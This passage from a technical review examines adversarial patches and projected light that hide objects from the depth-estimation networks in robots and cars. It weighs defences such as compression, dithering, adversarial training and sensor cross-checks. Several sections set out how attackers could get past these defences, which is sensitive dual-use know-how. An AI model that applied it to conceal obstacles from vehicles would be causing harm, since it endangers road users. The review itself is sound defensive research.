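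Many indoor robots also have a bumper with a contact switch, which works regardless of the depth map. The switch stops the robot only after contact, which is usually acceptable with a wall but less acceptable with a glass cabinet or a small child. The bumper also misses a shelf that juts out above it. An ultrasonic or infrared range sensor can detect an obstacle before contact, but only in the direction it faces.

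A stereo camera's second lens protects a robot less than one might expect. Xing and colleagues used patches to disrupt the depth map of a RealSense D435i, though they tested only the camera's output, not a robot's behaviour. Kusakabe and colleagues used projected light to hide a model sofa from a single-camera network, but one armrest remained in the depth map. A robot that avoided everything in its occupancy map would have steered around the armrest and might still have hit the rest of the sofa.

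## Defences and newer depth models

Designers can process the image before it reaches the depth network, train the network to resist attacks, or check the depth map against other evidence. Most published tests cover the first two approaches, and very few measure whether a defence makes the hidden object reappear in the depth map.

### Compression, blur and added noise

Input defences are meant to destroy the attacker's pattern while keeping the rest of the picture usable. JPEG compression discards fine detail, a median blur replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and added noise masks small differences in colour. None of these requires retraining the network. Guesmi and colleagues tested all three on the poster from *SAAM* and on the patch from *APARATE*. The table gives the mean deviation from the clean prediction, on each paper's normalised scale.

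| Defence | *SAAM*, with patch | *APARATE*, with patch | *APARATE*, defence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.55 | none |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 0.25 | 0.23 | not listed |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Median blur, sizes 5 to 20 | 0.14–0.18 | 0.12–0.15 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Added noise, 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.20–0.25 | 0.20–0.24 | 0.01–0.09 |

JPEG compression at quality 90, which people rarely notice, removed more than half of each patch's effect. Adding noise of 0.01 also halved the effect, which is odd because the training for both patches included random noise of up to 0.1. Neither paper repeats the undefended value for this experiment, so the tests may have started from a weaker patch or from different scenes. *SAAM* claims that its poster withstands the defences better than Yamanaka and colleagues' patch, but its tables give no figures for that patch.

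Median blur weakened the patches most, but it also distorted clean predictions most. At size 5 in *APARATE*, the predicted depth of the patched object deviated by 0.13 after blurring, and blur alone caused a deviation of 0.09. The patch's own effect on the blurred image could therefore range from 0.04, if both errors are in the same direction, to 0.22, if they are in opposite directions.

Zhao and colleagues tested their shape-varying patches against the same defences and against bit-depth reduction, which leaves fewer brightness levels. The depth error stayed above 10 m in most cases, compared with about 19 m without a defence. As before, median blur weakened the attack most and also distorted the clean predictions.

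### A smaller deviation can mean better concealment

These figures don't show whether the object reappeared, because none of the three papers reports the target error after a defence. Suppose, as before, that normalised disparity equals 5 m divided by distance. An object 6.25 m from the camera has a disparity of 0.80, and the wall behind it, at 9.1 m, has 0.55. If an undefended patch lowers the object's disparity by 0.58, the object appears at 22.7 m and looks like a hole in the wall. If compression more than halves that change, to 0.25, the object appears at 9.1 m, so the defence has hidden it against the wall.

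Light compression may not stop a patch from hiding a car on a road. To blend into a flat road, a car has to lose half its disparity on average, or 0.25 if it starts at 0.5. After light compression, the *APARATE* patch still caused a change of 0.23. The *SAAM* figures also cover only the pixels under the patch.

Wong and colleagues did measure how far predictions were from the attacker's target after a defence, but only for perturbations that moved the whole scene nearer or farther, for example by 5 or 10 per cent. When the target was 10 per cent away, their strongest perturbations missed it by about 0.5 per cent without blur and about 3 per cent after Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels. An attack with no effect would have missed by 9 to 11 per cent, so roughly 70 per cent of the shift survived the blur. Without blur, a perturbation a tenth as strong also missed by about 3 per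 cent, so an attacker could make up for the blur with a larger perturbation. Removing a single car is harder than scaling a scene, and blur might disrupt it more, but they did not test this.

### Attacks that anticipate the processing

*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) tested input defences on a newer model, DINOv2, a general-purpose image model with an added component that predicts depth in indoor scenes. The attacks, PGD and SIA, changed each pixel by at most 3 of 255 brightness steps to maximise the depth error. PGD is the standard method of repeated gradient steps. SIA also transforms parts of the picture at random during optimisation so that the perturbation survives later processing.

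| Processing | Error, no attack | Error, PGD | Error, SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 6.41 | 4.11 |
| JPEG | 0.57 | 1.41 | 3.62 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Strong diffusion denoising | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Dithering, 3 levels, then blur | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The errors are root mean squares, presumably in metres. Diffusion denoising uses an image generator to remove the perturbation. Dithering reduces each colour channel to a few levels and passes each pixel's rounding error on to neighbours not yet processed. With 3 levels per channel, dithering reduced accuracy on clean pictures only slightly and prevented most of the attack's damage.

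JPEG compression protected well against PGD but hardly at all against SIA, so a defence that looks adequate against an attacker unaware of it may fail against one who expects it. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, repeat a warning from earlier research that many input transformations only deprive the attacker of useful gradients. The attacker can get around this by approximating the transformation during optimisation. Belousov and colleagues tried this against dithering, ignoring the rounding step when computing gradients, and report that the defence still worked. None of the patch studies let the attacker approximate the defence.

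The good results for blur and dithering may not carry over to printed patches. A change of 3 brightness steps depends on fine detail, whereas patch designers penalise fine detail because a camera might not capture it. The average error is also too coarse to show whether one object is missing. If blur left the rest of the map with its usual error of 0.68 m, and one object covering 2 per cent of the picture appeared 2 m too far away, the error for the whole map would rise only to 0.73 m, which is about the value in the table for blur under PGD.

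Hu and Okatani proposed a different input defence in 2019, in which a second network selects the pixels that matter for depth and masks the rest. This is suited to faint perturbations spread over unimportant areas, but it could backfire against a patch. Yamanaka and colleagues found that the prediction around a patch depends almost entirely on the patch, so the mask might keep the patch and remove its surroundings.

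### Training without true distances

Adversarial training generates attacks during training and teaches the network to predict correctly despite them. Many depth networks learn from pairs of pictures without the true distances, so Wong and colleagues used the network's own prediction for the clean picture as the correct answer. After this training, their strongest perturbations, which aimed to change the predicted distances by 10 per cent, still came within about 5 per cent of the target, so they achieved about half of the intended shift. A network trained this way also learns to preserve any errors in its clean predictions.

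Cheng and colleagues avoided the need for a right answer by using a second view of the same scene:

1. The program pastes a flat picture of a car into two neighbouring frames of a street video, at matching positions for a chosen distance and viewing angle.
2. It alters the car in one frame so that the network predicts the greatest possible distance. It limits how many pixels may change, for example to a tenth of the car, but not how much each one changes.
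3. The network predicts depth from the altered frame.
4. Using this depth and the camera's movement, the program rebuilds the unaltered version of that frame from the other frame, and training reduces the difference between the two.

In symbols, training minimises

L = difference between I₁ and R(I₂, D(I₁ + δ))

where I₁ and I₂ are the unaltered frames, δ is the perturbation, D is the depth network, and R is the rebuilding step. With two cameras half a metre apart, a car 10 m away shifts by 36 pixels between the views. If the perturbation makes the network predict 20 m, the program looks for each pixel of the car after a shift of only 18 pixels, and the rebuilt car comes out distorted. The difference disappears when the predicted depth is right.

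Self-supervised adversarial training, the method of Cheng and colleagues, cut the mean depth error from 6.08 m to 0.25 m for a perturbation covering a tenth of the object. A version trained with depth labels cut it to 1.18 m. A third method, which trained the network to produce similar internal features for clean and attacked pictures, made predictions on clean pictures much worse. Cheng and colleagues report that their method loses almost no accuracy on clean pictures. Their extended paper, *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, also applies it to indoor scenes and to Manydepth.

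The training attacks only push objects farther away and aren't designed to match the background's depth. The defence may still help against blending, which also requires most of a car's surface to appear farther from the camera, but nobody has reported testing this. The example car at 7 m would need a mean depth error of about 17 m to disappear into the flat road, so it would stay plainly visible if the error remained near 0.25 m.

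The rebuilding step can also miss depth errors on plain surfaces and at long range. On a plain white van, a pixel 18 pixels away has the same colour as the correct one, so a wrong depth produces almost the same picture. At long range, with the same camera spacing, raising a car's predicted distance from 40 to 80 m changes the shift by only 4.5 pixels.

Zhao and colleagues attacked one of Cheng's hardened networks with a shape-varying patch. The patch had less effect than on the original network, but the hardened network made considerable errors on clean pictures, which conflicts with the claim that hardening causes almost no loss of accuracy. Their evidence for these errors is one set of depth maps with no error values, so the scene may be unusual. Hardening may also reduce accuracy on pasted cars without much effect on the average over whole street scenes.

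### Looking for the patch

A detector that searches the image for suspicious patterns doesn't use the depth map, so matching the background's depth perfectly doesn't help the attacker evade it. The pattern has to look ordinary. The poster in *SAAM* stays close to a real painting, and Cheng's earlier car patch imitates rust or dirt. An attacker who knows the detector can add its output to the loss and look for a pattern that satisfies both goals. This probably weakens the effect on depth, because the added requirement leaves fewer patterns to choose from.

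After finding a patch, the program could paint over it. This should work well for a patch in the middle of a car, at least on the network that van Dijk and de Croon examined, which hardly needed the area inside a car's outline. Painting over a pattern on the road would be riskier because it could also remove the shadow beneath a car. The program could also raise false alarms, because streets are full of posters and lettering. Searching only objects would miss patterns on the road, and searching for printed shapes could miss projected light and scratches on the lens.

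### Comparing frames and viewpoints

A defence can check for consistency over time by comparing successive depth maps or by comparing the depth map with the motion in the images. An object that blends in perfectly passes the first comparison, because if every map shows the same empty road, the maps agree with each other and with the vehicle's speed. Blending that works in only some frames would fail, but the attacker can optimise one pattern over several consecutive frames, as π-Jack does.

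Movement between video frames is harder to fake. Suppose the vehicle drives at 50 km/h towards a stationary car 30 m away that blends perfectly into the background of the depth map. A scratch halfway up the car's rear appears 18 pixels below the horizon, where the depth map shows road at 60 m. The scratch moves down the image faster than a point on the road at 60 m would.

| Time | True distance of the car | Scratch below the horizon | Road point below the horizon | Difference |
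|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 28.6 m | 18.9 pixels | 18.4 pixels | 0.4 pixels |
| 0.5 s | 23.1 m | 23.4 pixels | 20.4 pixels | 3.1 pixels |
| 1.0 s | 16.1 m | 33.5 pixels | 23.4 pixels | 10.1 pixels |

The difference is too small to rely on from one frame to the next. After half a second it is about 3 pixels, and the vehicle has just enough room left to stop. The program would also have to correct for the camera's tilt, because one degree of tilt moves the whole picture by 13 pixels.

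To pass this check, an attacker would have to disrupt the tracking of points on the car as well as the depth estimate. A repeating texture might do both, because the program could confuse one repetition with the next. The check can also fail in slow traffic. If the car ahead moves at half the vehicle's speed, the scratch initially moves down the picture at the same rate as the road point, so the blended depth looks right in that row.

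Depth networks that use several frames are still vulnerable to these attacks. *APARATE* affected Manydepth, which combines frames, almost as much as the single-frame Monodepth2. Cheng's car patch and the full-vehicle texture 3D2Fool had less effect on Manydepth than on Monodepth2, so using several frames may help against some attacks. But the two networks also differ in other ways, so these tests can't establish whether the extra frames caused the difference.

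A program can use a second viewpoint by comparing the depth map from one camera with the result of stereo matching. The attacker then needs a pattern that gives the same false depth in both. A car covered with the 3D2Fool texture remained visible to a stereo network, which suggests that the comparison would catch attacks made for one camera. Checking one stereo network against another is less promising, because both could make the same mistake and agree. In tests by Xing and colleagues, a patch optimised on PSMNet also had a strong effect on the other four stereo networks.

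### Lidar, radar and object detectors

Lidar gives the most direct check, because software can project each laser point into the picture and compare its measured distance with the predicted one. A lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically would place about 120 points on the rear of the example car at 30 m. Blending would go undetected only if those points also vanished or appeared at the road's distance, and a printed pattern has no obvious way to cause that. The check is weaker for thin objects. A post 10 cm wide at the same distance might receive a single column of points, which the software could discard as noise.

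The road may not be clear even when radar detects nothing, because software often filters out stationary objects. Small robots and drones may not carry radar.

Other sensors are also vulnerable. Cheng and colleagues mention research that used false signals or specially shaped objects to fool lidar or systems combining several sensors. Zhao and colleagues also list attacks on radar and ultrasonic sensors. In one of the lidar attacks they describe, relayed signals created false points nearer than the attacker's device, which adds an obstacle rather than hiding one. *SAAM* leaves combined attacks on cameras and lidar or radar to future work, so the studies of depth patches give no success rate for them.

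The result also depends on how the software handles sensors that give different distances. If it averages a lidar distance of 30 m with a blended camera depth of 60 m, it places the middle of the car at 45 m. If it always uses the nearer value, hiding the car from the camera has no effect, but an attacker can cause unnecessary braking by creating one false near reading.

Comparing the depth map with the output of an ordinary object detector can reveal an attack without an extra sensor. If the detector draws a box around a car but the depth inside the box matches the road behind it, one of the two is wrong. The size of the box also gives a rough distance to compare with the depth map. To evade this check, the attacker must also make the detector miss the car or misjudge its size. *SAAM* lists joint attacks on depth and detection as future work. The check can't help with objects that the detector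 has no label for, such as a fallen crate, and it may raise a false alarm for a picture of a car on the back of a lorry.

The depth network and the detector should also be independent. Belousov and colleagues point out that many systems reuse one general-purpose image model for several tasks, so a perturbation that disrupts this model can affect all of them. If the two networks share such a model, a single attack may cause both to miss the car.

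### Depth models in use in 2025 and 2026

Most attacks described so far targeted Monodepth2 and similar networks from around 2019 to 2021. The Depth Anything models were trained on much larger collections of images, many of them unlabelled. Metric foundation models are also trained on large and varied data, and they predict distances in metres for scenes and cameras outside their training set. Broader training might give a network more cues to an object's distance, so disturbing one cue would change its estimate less.

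*SAAM* includes a limited comparison of model designs. The untargeted poster changed the predictions of two transformers, MIMdepth and GLPdepth, by 0.47 and 0.49, and those of DiverseDepth, a convolutional network, by 0.62. MIMdepth is trained on pictures with parts hidden, and its developers report better resistance to noise, blur, bad weather and attacks.

This is a reduction of about a fifth to a quarter from DiverseDepth, but 98 to 99 per cent of the patch area still changed by more than the threshold on both transformers. The reduction also doesn't show that the transformers protect against blending, because the object in front of the wall at 9.1 m only had to lose 0.25 to disappear, much less than the 0.47 that the poster caused on MIMdepth. Neither transformer belongs to the Depth Anything family.

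For general-purpose image models, there is more evidence on ordinary image damage. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, applied nine kinds of damage, including compression, fog, blur and noise, to the inputs of six CLIP and DINOv2 models. Such a model turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. One of their measures is

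R = (1 − smallest cosine similarity) ÷ 2

taken over all pairs of embeddings from damaged versions of the same picture. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so R is zero if the damage changes nothing. Another measure is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings.

Liu and colleagues found that the models were generally not robust, although CLIP's transformers did better than its convolutional networks of similar size. Damage also made depth maps worse, and the mean squared error rose roughly in line with the change in the embedding. The researchers improved robustness with further training that kept the models useful for other tasks.

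Such results don't predict resistance to concealment, because fog and compression aren't designed to exploit a network's weak points, as an attack is. In tests by Belousov and colleagues, JPEG compression raised the depth error of DINOv2 from 0.55 to only 0.57, while an adversarial perturbation of at most 3 brightness steps raised it to 6.41. An embedding that describes the whole picture may also change very little when one small object disappears from the depth map.

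The DINOv2 result is relevant to Depth Anything, whose models use DINOv2 to extract image features. But training these models also changes DINOv2, so the error figures may not carry over. The attack was also designed to ruin the whole depth map, so the result doesn't show whether an attacker could remove one object and leave the rest intact.

Kusakabe and colleagues' projection attack on the small version of Depth Anything v2 is the clearest direct test of concealment on a recent model. The attack hid most of a model locker but not its edges. The search needed more patterns than on the older network, but the two tests used different objects, so this doesn't show that the newer model is harder to fool.

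No published test appears to have used a printed patch or texture to match an object's predicted depth to its background on a Depth Anything model or a metric foundation model. Hardening these models through adversarial training, as Cheng and colleagues did with Monodepth2, would be difficult. Belousov and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding for models of this size, and it doesn't suit systems in which several tasks share one fixed image model.
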